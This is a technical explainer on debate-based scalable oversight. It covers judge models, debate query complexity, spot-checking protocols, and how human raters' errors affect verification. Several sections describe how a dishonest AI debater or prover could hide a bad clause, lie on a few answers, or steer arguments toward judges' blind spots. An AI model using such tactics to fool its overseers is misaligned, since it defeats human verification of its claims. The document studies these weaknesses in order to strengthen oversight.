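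The lower bound also assumes that H could give any pattern of answers. Real human judgments are related to one another, and a checker that used those relationships could get information about many leaves from a single answer. This is why Li and colleagues conclude that handling a broader class of problems requires relaxing the black-box assumption. A structural assumption about the argument only restates the condition they already have. For example, the robustness that Chen and colleagues require of a computation implies low fractional block sensitivity.

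The paper also suggests that a protocol that exploits the limits on what Alice can compute might get past the barrier, but nobody has found one. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, however much computation it takes, and the sampling protocol doesn't use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

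## A judge who answers single questions compared with a judge who reads the whole input

Doubly efficient debate and the protocols built on it model human judgment as an oracle, H, separate from the verifier. The theory of debate also includes two kinds of judge that have no oracle. One may read the entire input and debate, while the other reads only a few bits. In results about these judges, the same words, such as "query" and "constant", often refer to different quantities.

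### The judge who may read everything

Irving and colleagues' 2018 theory models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that takes as input the question, both agents' answers and every statement in the debate.

Polynomial time is a loose restriction because it lets the judge read every clause of a contract and compare it with every other clause. For the contract with 500 clauses, the judge could check all 124,750 pairs alone at no cost in the model, even though this is the $2 million job that debate is supposed to avoid.

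This judge reaches PSPACE because any PSPACE problem can take the form of a game in which two players alternate for polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time rule picks the winner from the record. The judge applies that rule. In a debate about who wins a position in Go, for example, the debaters play the game out, and the judge checks that the moves were legal and counts the score. An amateur can do this without knowing which moves were good.

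Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of an input too large for a human judge to read, such as a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet. They also considered a judge who could follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. The PSPACE result still holds for such a judge if each statement has polynomial size, though they thought people might judge less well this way. To save human time, they proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates, but the PSPACE result has no variable for human effort.

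### Three judges side by side

In doubly efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, H, separate from the judge. The judge is a small program that reads a few positions in the transcript and queries H. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, has no H. Its judge reads a few bits of the input and the debate, and can then compute for any length of time.

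| | 2018 judge | 2023 verifier | 2026 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may read | The whole input and debate | Selected positions in the transcript | A limited number of bits of the input and debate |
| Where human judgment enters | The algorithm stands for the person | Queries to H | Nowhere separately |
| What the theory counts or limits | Judge's time and number of rounds | Debater time, verifier time and queries to H | Bits read |
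| Honest debater | Unlimited computing power | Polynomial time | Unlimited computing power |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Problems decided | PSPACE, with polynomially many rounds | P^H, or NP^H if Alice has a witness, when answers are fixed | PSPACE/poly, with O(log n) bits read |

PSPACE/poly is a slightly larger class than PSPACE. It allows the machine a hint of polynomial length that depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

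### Too little time and too little information

Debate can make up for a judge's lack of computing power. The number of primes up to 2^n depends only on n, but the judge in the 2018 paper can't count them all. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one number, which the judge can test for primality.

Missing information is a different problem. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss where Alice says heads, Bob says tails and nobody shows the judge the coin. Debate is useless here because Alice can make the same argument however the coin landed, and neither a longer debate nor a faster judge would change that.

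"AI Safety via Debate" uses an experiment with handwritten digits to show how much a judge can learn from a little reliable information. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and could choose which pixels to reveal but not falsify them.

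With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have won. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2 percent when the pixels were random and 85.2 percent when the debaters chose them.

Irving and colleagues describe this design as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The agents used their skill to choose which pixels to reveal, but each pixel was a fact about the image that the judge could trust. If the agents had been free to invent pixels, the judge could only have guessed. In doubly efficient debate, H's answers play the same role as the pixels, giving the judge facts it can trust.

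### Why at least one human answer is necessary

Let z be a single question to H, such as "Would an expert accept this clause?", with the clause quoted in full. The task is to output H's answer. No debate protocol can decide this task if the verifier never queries H, however capable the debaters are.

The proof compares two oracles, H-yes and H-no. They answer z differently and agree on every other question. Alice and Bob hold one debate as follows:

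1. Alice uses the honest strategy that the protocol prescribes when the oracle is H-yes.
2. Bob uses the honest strategy that it prescribes when the oracle is H-no.
3. They respond to each other's messages until the last round, and the verifier picks a winner.

If the real oracle is H-yes, Alice is honest and Bob is lying about one answer, so completeness requires Alice to win with probability above 1/2. If the real oracle is H-no, Bob is honest and Alice is lying, so soundness requires her to win with probability below 1/2. But the verifier has the same input and messages in both cases, and no other source of information. Alice's chance of winning is therefore the same in both cases, so the protocol must fail for at least one of the two oracles.

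The dishonest debater needs no extra computing power, since it only reverses one answer. Questioning separate copies of the debaters doesn't help the judge, because every copy of Alice can answer as if the oracle were H-yes and every copy of Bob as if it were H-no.

Asking H about anything other than z wouldn't help, because the two oracles differ only on z. Li and colleagues use the same observation in their lower bound, where two runs with the same random choices stay identical until the checker asks a question on which the oracles differ. So in the debate above, the verifier must query z with probability at least c − s, the gap between completeness and soundness. That is at least one debate in five when c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and every debate when c = 1 and s = 0.

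Cross-examination needs at most one query when answers are fixed, so this task needs exactly one. Larger tasks also need only one because there are two debaters. Chen and colleagues explain that with a single prover and a fragile computation, the verifier would have to check every oracle call.

The proof assumes that the verifier can't rule out either oracle in advance. If experts have already accepted an identical clause and their answers never change, then H-no is impossible and nobody needs to ask them again.

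### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* studies how little of a debate the judge, called the verifier, has to read. It fixes a function f that takes n input bits and returns yes or no. Everyone knows f, and the debaters also know the input x. They take turns writing bits. The verifier then reads bits from x and from the debate, one at a time, and can choose each position based on what it has read so far.

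The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that the verifier must be allowed to read for some protocol to let the honest debater always force the correct verdict. The paper calls each bit read a "query", but no human answers it. Below, "query" still means a question put to H, and "bit read" means the paper's unit.

A slip in the definition's wording could mislead anyone implementing it. According to one sentence, the verifier knows x and the debaters don't. But the formal conditions let the debaters' strategies depend on x, and a later remark confirms that both debaters see it. Every bit of x that the verifier reads adds to its computation.

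DQC doesn't include the length of the debate or anyone's computing time. The verifier can always ignore the debaters, read the whole input and compute f, so DQC(f) is at most n.

Much lower numbers are possible if f has a small circuit. For a circuit with s gates, each with two inputs,

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3,

where the logarithm is to base 2 and rounded up. The bound comes from the circuit version of cross-examination, where the verifier reads log s bits to find the gate that Bob names and three more to check it.

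If Alice writes the true values, no gate fails this check. If her answer is wrong, at least one gate must fail, because if every gate passed, every value up to the output would follow correctly from the real input bits and her answer would be right.

A different protocol works better for some shallow circuits. It adapts a game by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson to circuits made of AND and OR gates. Suppose Alice says that the output is 1 and Bob says it is 0. They start at the output gate and move toward the inputs:

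- At an AND gate, Bob names an input that he says is 0, because an AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one input is 0.
- At an OR gate, Alice names an input that she says is 1, because an OR gate outputs 1 only if at least one input is 1.
- When they reach a bit of x, the verifier reads it. Alice wins if it is 1.

An honest debater can always move to a gate whose true value supports its side. The verifier reads one bit per level and one bit of the input, so DQC(f) is at most the circuit's depth plus 1. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, this bound is 1,001 bits, while cross-examination gives a bound of 23.

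### Where "around 20" comes from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that for an input of a million bits, verification requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity". The 20 comes from log n, which is about 19.9 for a million. In their theorems, however, log n is a lower bound on the number of queries for functions that depend on every input bit.

The lower bound follows from the number of positions the verifier could read. The first position is fixed, the second can depend on the bit read first, and so on. With ℓ reads, all the branches together contain at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions. If f depends on a bit outside these positions, changing that bit can reverse the correct answer without changing anything the verifier might read. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n. For a million input bits, 19 reads are too few because they can cover only 524,287 positions, while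 20 reads can cover 1,048,575.

Some functions come very close to this minimum. Suppose f is 1 if all million bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Bob uses 20 bits to name a position where he says there is a 0, and the verifier reads that position. This takes 21 bits in total.

For more complex functions, the proven upper bound grows with the size of the circuit. It is 23 bits for a million gates, 43 for a trillion and 63 for a million trillion. These numbers are tiny compared with a million-bit input, so the practical conclusion mostly holds, but "regardless of the computational complexity" is too strong. The claim fails completely for arbitrary functions. A rule for reading ℓ bits takes roughly ℓ × 2^ℓ bits to write down, whereas a typical function of n bits takes 2^n. The verifier must therefore read nearly a million bits for almost every function of a million bits. Those functions lie outside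 PSPACE/poly.

Proving that a particular problem needs many more than 20 bits is also hard. If a problem in NP had a DQC of at least log n + 6, the upper bound would give log s + 3 ≥ log n + 6, so its circuits would need at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n gates. Proving that a specific NP problem requires the verifier to read 26 bits of a million-bit input would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

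### Turning a full reader into a sparse reader

The main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* is that the functions with a DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Each direction of the proof converts one kind of judge into another.

The proof that a verifier needs to read only O(log n) bits for every problem in PSPACE/poly starts from the 2018 judge. For inputs of length n, this judge can be written as a circuit with m gates, where m is polynomial in n. The debaters first hold the ordinary debate. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit as it evaluates this debate, and Bob names a gate whose value is wrong. The verifier reads log m + 3 bits instead of running the judge. If the circuit has n² gates and n is a million, the verifier reads 43 bits.

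For the other direction, suppose the verifier reads at most a × log n bits for some constant a. Its reading rule contains fewer than n^a positions. The debaters can skip any round whose messages the verifier would never read, since the honest debater can imagine an arbitrary message from its opponent and continue from there, so the debate has polynomial length. The reading rule fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint in PSPACE/poly. A polynomial-time judge with this table can settle the debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

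Compressing the judge this way requires knowing every gate in the judge's circuit, which is reasonable for a computer program but not for a person. Alice can't write down the gate values of a lawyer's reasoning, and Bob can't point to the wrong one. The paper lists a version of this problem as open for judges, such as large language models, whose structure the debaters can't exploit. Doubly efficient debate avoids it by asking a person for the answer instead of simulating how they reach it.

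### Whether random reading helps

Choosing positions at random doesn't let a verifier read many fewer bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on all n input bits, a randomized verifier with an error rate of at most 1/3 must read at least log n − 3 of them, which is 17 for a million-bit input.

The proof has the same structure as the one with two oracles. For each position i, there are two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different correct answers. One debater plays honestly for the first input and the other debater plays honestly for the second, so the same debate is valid for both inputs. The verifier can tell the two cases apart only by reading bit i.

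A fixed reading rule that makes fewer than log n − 3 reads contains fewer than n/8 positions. For at least 7/8 of the pairs, it gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong on one of them. On a random input from all the pairs, it therefore errs with probability at least 7/16, which is above 1/3. Choosing among several such rules at random can't lower the average error below that of the best rule.

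Conversely, a verifier without randomness never needs to read many more bits than a randomized one. If the randomized verifier reads q bits, then q + log(2k + n) + 10 bits are enough without randomness, where 2k is the length of the original debate and n is the length of the input, both in bits. For an input and a debate of a million bits each, the difference is about 31 bits.

The lower bound is consistent with an older theorem that seems to contradict it, because the two results count different bits. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, showed that a polynomial-time verifier can decide any PSPACE problem by tossing O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That constant excludes bits of the input, all of which the verifier may read, whereas DQC includes every input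 bit the verifier reads.

*Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, later shortened these debates to nearly the size of the original judge's circuit. The debaters must encode their messages redundantly, so that when the claim is false, the honest opponent can keep the debate far from any record that the original judge would accept. The debater defending the claim then adds a specially encoded proof that the original judge would accept the record. If the claim is false, the record differs in many places from any acceptable one, so checking a few random positions exposes the problem with a probability that doesn't shrink as the debate grows.

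The coin tosses account for most of the apparent saving in Drucker's version. For a circuit with s gates, his verifier tosses a little more than log s coins to determine where it looks. In cross-examination, Bob's message determines where the verifier looks, and reading that message takes log s bits.

### Bits, sentences and judgments

Suppose M asks H about a million separate items and outputs 1 if every answer is yes. Bob names an item that he says people would reject, and the verifier checks the answer for that item. In doubly efficient debate, this requires one human answer. If the million human answers are instead the input bits of f, the same debate requires 21 bits: 20 to name the item and one for the answer. With a billion items, the first case still requires one human answer, and the second requires 31 bits.

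The constant and the logarithm are both correct. The constant is the number of judgments that people make, while the logarithm mostly measures the length of an address that a machine can look up. None of the 20 bits is a legal opinion, so multiplying them by the lawyers' rate of $16 to get $320 would be meaningless.

A human also has to read more than one bit to answer a question. A lawyer who answers a 300-character question about a clause has to read 2,400 bits, which may take 20 seconds, and then think about the clause, which may take five minutes. DQC counts neither the reading time nor the thinking time.

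*Debate is efficient with your time* presents its count as a measure of how much human time oversight takes, which fits if a person does the reading. But once f and its circuit are public, a simple program can replace the person by looking up Bob's gate and checking it against a table. A person is needed only when the dispute depends on information the program doesn't have, such as an expert's opinion of a clause.

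A constant can be larger than a logarithm. When human answers vary, the published protocol for K = 1 uses a constant 19.9 million of them to check one disputed step, while the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

### The price of efficient debaters

Debates with the 2018 and 2026 judges can decide any problem in PSPACE because the honest debater can do unlimited computation. One example is the earlier question of whether the first party in a negotiation can force a good outcome. A negotiation with 50 turns and ten options at each turn has 10^50 possible endings. Alice plays the first party, Bob plays the other side, and H judges the final terms.

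This debate needs 50 short messages and one human answer. If the first party can force a good outcome, an Alice who plays perfectly will win. But finding the right moves may require searching a tree too large for any real system, so the protocol is unusable in general, even though it needs as little human input as possible.

Debaters with unlimited computation can argue about an exponentially long transcript that nobody writes out, because they know what it would contain at any point the opponent picks. Doubly efficient debate excludes such protocols by requiring the honest debater to run in polynomial time. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in their 2023 paper, its theorems therefore cover only computations that a human could have verified by reading a complete transcript of polynomial length.

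Complexity theorists widely believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP, so the restriction probably rules out a lot. Longer arguments alone wouldn't let real debaters settle those problems. As Li and colleagues note, finding the flawed part of an argument can take far more computation than writing the argument, which is how obfuscated arguments arise.

### Counting both reading and human answers

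A theory could count bits read and human answers together. If the human answers are fixed and the debaters have unlimited computing power, the existing protocols suggest how. The judge's circuit gets a special gate for H, which takes an l-bit question and returns the human answer. As before, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate.

If Bob names a gate that calls H, the verifier reads log m bits to find the gate, l bits for the question and one bit for Alice's answer, and then asks a human the question. With a trillion gates and a question of 2,400 bits, this comes to 2,441 bits and one human answer. If Bob names an ordinary gate, the verifier needs only 43 bits and doesn't ask a human.

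This is only an upper bound for the easiest case. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how human value queries would affect the overall budget, and whether O(log n) bits are still enough when the debaters have limited computing power. Random human answers would complicate the count further, because the verifier would need a sample of answers for the disputed step, and the sample size would depend on K.

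## When one untrusted prover is enough

Every protocol so far has two debaters, and the verifier relies on the honest one to find the other's mistake. If Alice lies and Bob stays silent, a false claim passes. A protocol in which a single untrusted prover can convince the verifier only of true claims would remove this risk. Complexity theorists have had such protocols since around 1990, but the standard ones fail when the computation includes human answers.

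### Questions that H can't answer

Shamir's theorem, that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any PSPACE claim, depends on rewriting logic as arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also accept other numbers.

A small counting problem shows why this helps. The prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four settings of x and y or, equivalently, that p(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) sums to 3 over them.

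1. The prover adds p(x, 0) and p(x, 1) and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where x + 1 is 6. The prover sends p(5, y) = 5 − 4y, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's last formula gives −23, and the verifier calculates p(5, 7) directly to confirm it.

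A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, and the verifier catches it in the last check. With 100 variables, the verifier needs about 100 such rounds instead of checking 2^100 settings.

H causes a problem in the last check. Suppose p depends on whether people would accept the clause whose binary number is xy. The verifier now needs H's answer for x = 5 and y = 7, but 5 and 7 aren't bits, so no such clause exists.

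No other proof technique can fully remove this limit on a single prover. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1994) shows that a single prover can't cover all of PSPACE relative to a random oracle, a black box whose answers are independent coin tosses made in advance. The same is true even of co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" has a witness. One such problem is whether people would accept every one of an astronomical number of possible clauses. If one clause is bad, a single prover can claim that all of them are acceptable and the verifier has almost no chance of finding the exception, but a second debater could name it.

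### Why debate still works, and a heuristic

Debate doesn't need polynomials, because a PSPACE problem is already a game of alternating moves. Alice and Bob can play the game, and the verifier tests only the bits they picked. If the test queries H, it asks an ordinary question that H can answer. The PSPACE result for the 2018 judge therefore still holds when any black box is added.

Based on this contrast, UK AISI's alignment team has proposed the heuristic that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it at non-Boolean inputs such as 5 and 7. Chen and colleagues cite this heuristic as motivation for their work.

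The team stresses that this is only a heuristic, meant for messy settings where people do the checking, and that it has no exact definition of a non-relativizing result. Someone might find a useful exception, which the team would welcome because non-relativizing methods are often more powerful. The team considers relativization necessary but not sufficient. Giving everyone the same black box models the limits of human intuition but not those of machine intuition, so modeling obfuscated arguments requires a second oracle.

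### An output that hinges on every answer

Few users need all of PSPACE. A more modest goal is to take a computation that makes t queries to H and have one prover convince a verifier who makes far fewer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2025, proved that this is impossible in general. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".)

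The hard problem uses the XOR of many answers. Suppose M asks H 10,000 questions and outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd. The number is even, but a dishonest prover claims it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, runs the honest prover's program with the opposite answer to that question, and sends the resulting messages.

An honest prover would send exactly these messages if H had given the opposite answer to one question. The claim would then be true, and the verifier would have to accept it. The verifier can distinguish the two cases only by asking that question, and it can't tell in advance which question that is. With 100 queries, it finds the question at most 1 percent of the time. Even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time on true claims and a third of the time on false ones, it needs at least 3,333 queries.

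More rounds of interaction don't help. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because telling this lie takes hardly more computation than answering honestly. Barbara and colleagues also show that if the prover supplies a witness that takes t steps to check, the prover's messages can't in general be much shorter than t bits.

The same reasoning applies to the contract with 10,000 clauses. A prover can hide one bad clause by sending the messages an honest prover would send for a sound contract. The verifier would need thousands of answers to find it, at a cost of more than $50,000. In a debate, Bob names the clause and one $16 answer settles the dispute.

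### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting which computations they cover. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of H's answers never changes its output. If a changed answer leads to different later queries, only the changed answer counts toward ε. With 10,000 queries and ε = 1 percent, any 100 answers can be wrong without affecting the output.

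Their simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. It condenses the record into a short fingerprint and sends that to the verifier.
2. The prover proves that it has a record with this fingerprint, and that the program, given the recorded answers, would ask the recorded questions and output 1.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions in the record, and the prover reveals those entries.
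4. The verifier puts each revealed question to H and accepts only if every answer matches.

The fingerprint is the top of a hash tree. The prover hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. To reveal an entry, it also sends the hashes along the path to the top, about 14 of them for 10,000 entries. To change an entry afterward without changing the fingerprint, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash. It therefore must choose any false entries before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

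The proof in step 2 doesn't involve H. Checking whether a program would behave a certain way given a fixed list of answers is an ordinary computation, so a standard method by Joe Kilian works, and the verifier doesn't have to read the record. People are needed only to check whether the recorded answers are genuine.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 1/e², or about 13.5 percent. If at most a fraction ε are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. The theorem states a looser error bound of 1/2.

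### The price at 1 percent

For ε = 1 percent, the verifier needs 200 human answers. At the lawyers' rate, these cost $3,200 and take about 17 hours, compared with $160,000 and 833 hours for all 10,000. A computation with a million queries would also need only 200 answers. Reducing the chance of missing a false record to 1 percent takes 459 answers, which cost about $7,300.

Chen and colleagues give four protocols, and the others have hidden factors. In the table, the error is 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels when later questions depend on earlier answers. The last column uses σ = 7, for an error below 1 percent, and d = 10.

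| Assumption | Liars covered | Queries to H | At ε = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any | O(σ/ε) | 700 times a constant |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Any | O(σd/ε), times logarithms | 7,000 times logarithms and a constant |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Polynomial time | O(1/ε) | 200, with error 1/2 |
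| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | 1, since ε plays no role |

With ten levels, the logarithms raise 7,000 to about 34,000 before the constant is included, so that protocol would need more answers than the 10,000-query computation itself. It protects against a liar with unlimited computing power, who could break the hash. Instead of a hash, the prover sends checksums that determine the record. The verifier then works backward through the levels, checking a few entries at each one.

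The 200-answer protocol also rejects a claim over a single honest mistake. A prover that predicts H correctly 99.9 percent of the time will get at least one of the 200 sampled answers wrong in about 18 percent of runs, and the verifier will then reject a true claim. Robustness would allow a rule that tolerates a few mismatches, although the paper doesn't analyze one. With 800 samples and up to three mismatches allowed, this prover would pass about 99 percent of the time, while a prover with more than 1 percent false answers would pass at most about 4 percent of the time.

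### Whether human judgment is robust

Robustness depends on both the computation and H. Chen and colleagues consider it a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that changes if a few answers change doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

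Asking many lawyers the same question works well against scattered mistakes but poorly against a prover that lies. Suppose M asks 101 lawyers about each of the 10,000 clauses, and all of them reject one clause. To hide that rejection, the prover has to falsify 51 of the 1.01 million answers, or 0.005 percent. A larger panel doesn't help, because the prover still has to falsify about the same fraction of the answers. The spot check would need about 40,000 answers, four times as many as M would need to ask one lawyer about every clause.

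No cleverer form of redundancy can fix this if answers about one clause reveal nothing about the others. In that case, the hidden-clause argument rules out any version of the contract check that is robust at 1 percent, for which 200 answers would be enough.

The assumption is more plausible when many judgments each carry a little weight. Suppose the caffeine researcher's search finds 40,000 studies, and misjudging any 400 of them wouldn't change the conclusion. The spot check would then need 200 expert answers instead of 40,000. The assumption could fail if one trial were huge, because misjudging it alone might change the pooled result.

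Close votes are also a problem. If M takes the majority of 10,000 answers and 4,950 are yes, 51 false answers are enough to reverse the result, and a sample of 200 misses all of them about 36 percent of the time. The formal definition excludes such cases by requiring robustness on every input, but the protocol doesn't test for that robustness. Li and colleagues have Bob test each argument during the debate. Their condition, low fractional block sensitivity, includes this kind of robustness as a special case.

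Random sampling alone is enough for a simple poll. A prover is useful when working out the questions or combining the answers takes a lot of computation.

### One query when the oracle is a polynomial

The low-degree protocol works even for fragile computations. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree and that everyone can query it at any point, not just at strings of bits. The prover finds a polynomial G such that G(1) is the first question, G(2) is the second and so on, and a polynomial F that does the same for the answers. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation outputs 1 with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u).

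If one answer is false, F is the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k points. For a computation with a million gates and an oracle of degree 100, k is 100 million. A check at a random point out of 2^128 would therefore miss the false answer with probability at most about 3 in 10^31. Spot-checking the answers themselves would almost never find a single false one, but a single false answer changes F at nearly every point.

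Human judgment is simple enough for this protocol, because every yes-or-no function of l bits is a polynomial of degree at most l when each bit has its own variable. The paper's formal definition uses only one variable, which seems to be a mistake. A nonconstant polynomial of degree k in one variable takes each value at most k times, so one of low degree can't equal 0 or 1 on all 2^l questions. Taken literally, the definition would exclude every yes-or-no oracle that doesn't always give the same answer. The paper's database example avoids this problem by using several variables.

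The main obstacle is that G(u) is almost never a string of bits, so the verifier has to ask H the same kind of impossible question as in Shamir's proof. Someone could calculate the missing value from H's answers to all the real questions, but there are 2^2,400 possible questions of 300 characters. If H were a database with a billion entries, its owner could do the calculation, but the verifier would have to trust the owner.

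Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model can learn. Such a model might be able to answer at any point, but the verifier would then check the claim against the model's judgments instead of people's.

### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a single-prover method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever answers a question also signs the question and answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that the computation outputs 1 when it uses them. The verifier checks this proof without querying H.

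The method is mainly for privacy. For example, it can show that medical records support a fitness-for-work assessment without revealing the records to the employer. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this isn't possible for every computation without signatures, even with debate.

The verifier makes no queries, but people still have to answer every query in the computation, because a prover can predict what a lawyer would say but can't produce the lawyer's signature. For the contract with 10,000 clauses, this costs the full $160,000. Signatures save human effort only when several parties need to check the same result, because they can all use one set of answers. Those parties all have to trust the signers to give genuine answers and protect their keys.

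### Whether debate needs two equal systems, one of them truthful

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols, an honest debater with polynomial time can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, so Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able systems doesn't apply. In this respect, the protocols' guarantee is stronger than that of the 200-answer spot check, which holds only against liars limited to polynomial time. A prover with unlimited computing power could find a second record with the same fingerprint and reveal whichever answers pass the check.

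They also doubt that the debaters will have the right incentives and that one of them will be truthful. This doubt is harder to answer because the soundness guarantee applies only if Bob is honest. Supporters of debate can reply that training rewards Bob for exposing false claims, but the theorems don't show that this will make him honest.

A single-prover protocol also needs an honest prover, but only to get true claims accepted. If the prover misbehaves, the user may lose a correct answer, but a false claim still passes no more often than the theorem allows. The spot check is therefore attractive for robust computations, where doing without Bob raises the cost from $16 to $3,200. When a single bad clause can ruin the contract, the user must either rely on Bob or pay for thousands of answers.

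## How far real human judges behave like the oracle

When one $16 answer settles a debate, the verdict is only as reliable as that answer. This problem doesn't arise in the model, because the oracle H defines what is correct. Defining human error requires a second standard, such as the view the same lawyers would reach after a week of research. A question is misjudged if their ordinary answer differs from that considered view.

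### One misjudged clause among 10,000

If lawyers misjudge 0.1 percent of clauses, then in a contract with 10,000 clauses they misjudge 10 on average, and almost certainly at least one.

If the contract is sound, a dishonest Bob needs to name only one acceptable clause that the lawyers would reject. He wins one time in 1,000 if he picks a clause at random, but almost every time if he can predict the lawyers' mistakes, even if Alice knows the clause is fine.

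A dishonest Alice will find it harder to win if someone else wrote the contract. Lawyers would have to misjudge every bad clause, whether that is only clause 6,203 or several, because Bob can point to any one that they would judge correctly. But if Alice drafts the contract herself, she can search through 10,000 harmful clauses for the ten or so that lawyers would approve.

Debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots, as the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*. UK AISI makes a similar point about training in its research agenda. Learning theory usually treats a system's remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, a capable system controls where they occur.

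### What more raters can fix

Asking several lawyers and taking the majority answer helps if their mistakes are independent. If each lawyer errs 0.1 percent of the time, the chance of misjudging at least one of 10,000 clauses falls to about 3 percent with panels of three and 0.01 percent with panels of five.

The table makes the less favorable assumption that each lawyer misreads 10 percent of ordinary clauses. The last column covers a clause that 80 percent of lawyers misread because they share a misconception.

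| Lawyers per question | Majority wrong on an ordinary clause | At least one such error among 10,000 clauses | Majority wrong on the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Almost certain | 80% |
| 9 | 0.09% | Almost certain | 98.0% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 29% | 99.6% |
| 23 | 0.00005% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

As before, nine lawyers are enough if nobody can predict their mistakes. If the same lawyers serve on every panel and a debater has learned what each tends to misread, the panel has to be right about every clause. That takes about 23 lawyers, which costs $368 per disputed step.

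When judges share a misconception, a larger panel only makes the wrong answer more certain. Voudouris likewise expects juries to help when jurors' errors are mostly uncorrelated, but to amplify errors that jurors share. According to the Alignment Project, UK AISI's program of open research problems, human judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges.

### Flawed oracles and imperfect debaters

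Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the question of debaters who predict H only approximately. They also left open whether debate could still work if H were wrong on a random set of questions, or on an arbitrary set of limited size.

If H can be wrong on an arbitrary set of questions, the contract check fails even if that set contains just one question. Suppose H accepts clause 6,203. Every query returns the same answer whether the clause is acceptable or H has wrongly accepted a bad one, so the verifier can't distinguish the two cases, whatever the debaters write. A positive result would have to exclude computations that depend on a single answer.

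Random errors are easier to handle, because H's mistakes on different wordings of a question are then independent. If M asks about each clause in five wordings and takes the majority answer, and H misjudges 0.1 percent of wordings, about one clause in 100 million gets the wrong answer. That is safe for a contract someone else wrote, but not if Alice can search through a billion possible clauses, since about ten of them would still get the wrong answer. Human mistakes are also unlikely to be this random, because a lawyer who misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it in all five wordings.

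Robust arguments can tolerate some error of every kind. In Li and colleagues' example with three levels and 66 supporting papers out of 99 at each split, the answers to 287,496 final questions support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 4,913 of those answers must be false. Even if raters misjudge 0.1 percent of the supporting questions and Alice places her lies there, she can hide only about 287 lies, so Bob's random choices still expose her in about 1.6 percent of runs.

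An honest Alice can also have her claim rejected, because one loss in 293 runs is enough. If her answer differs from the raters' on 0.1 percent of final questions, she loses at least one run about a quarter of the time. The user could instead hold 1,000 runs and tolerate a few losses, since an honest Alice would lose about one run and a dishonest Alice would lose about 16.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which sub-claim to pursue. The Alignment Project asks whether a protocol could work with less accurate estimates, which is still an open problem.

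### Letting Bob reject human answers

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the computation queries H on one of these questions, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

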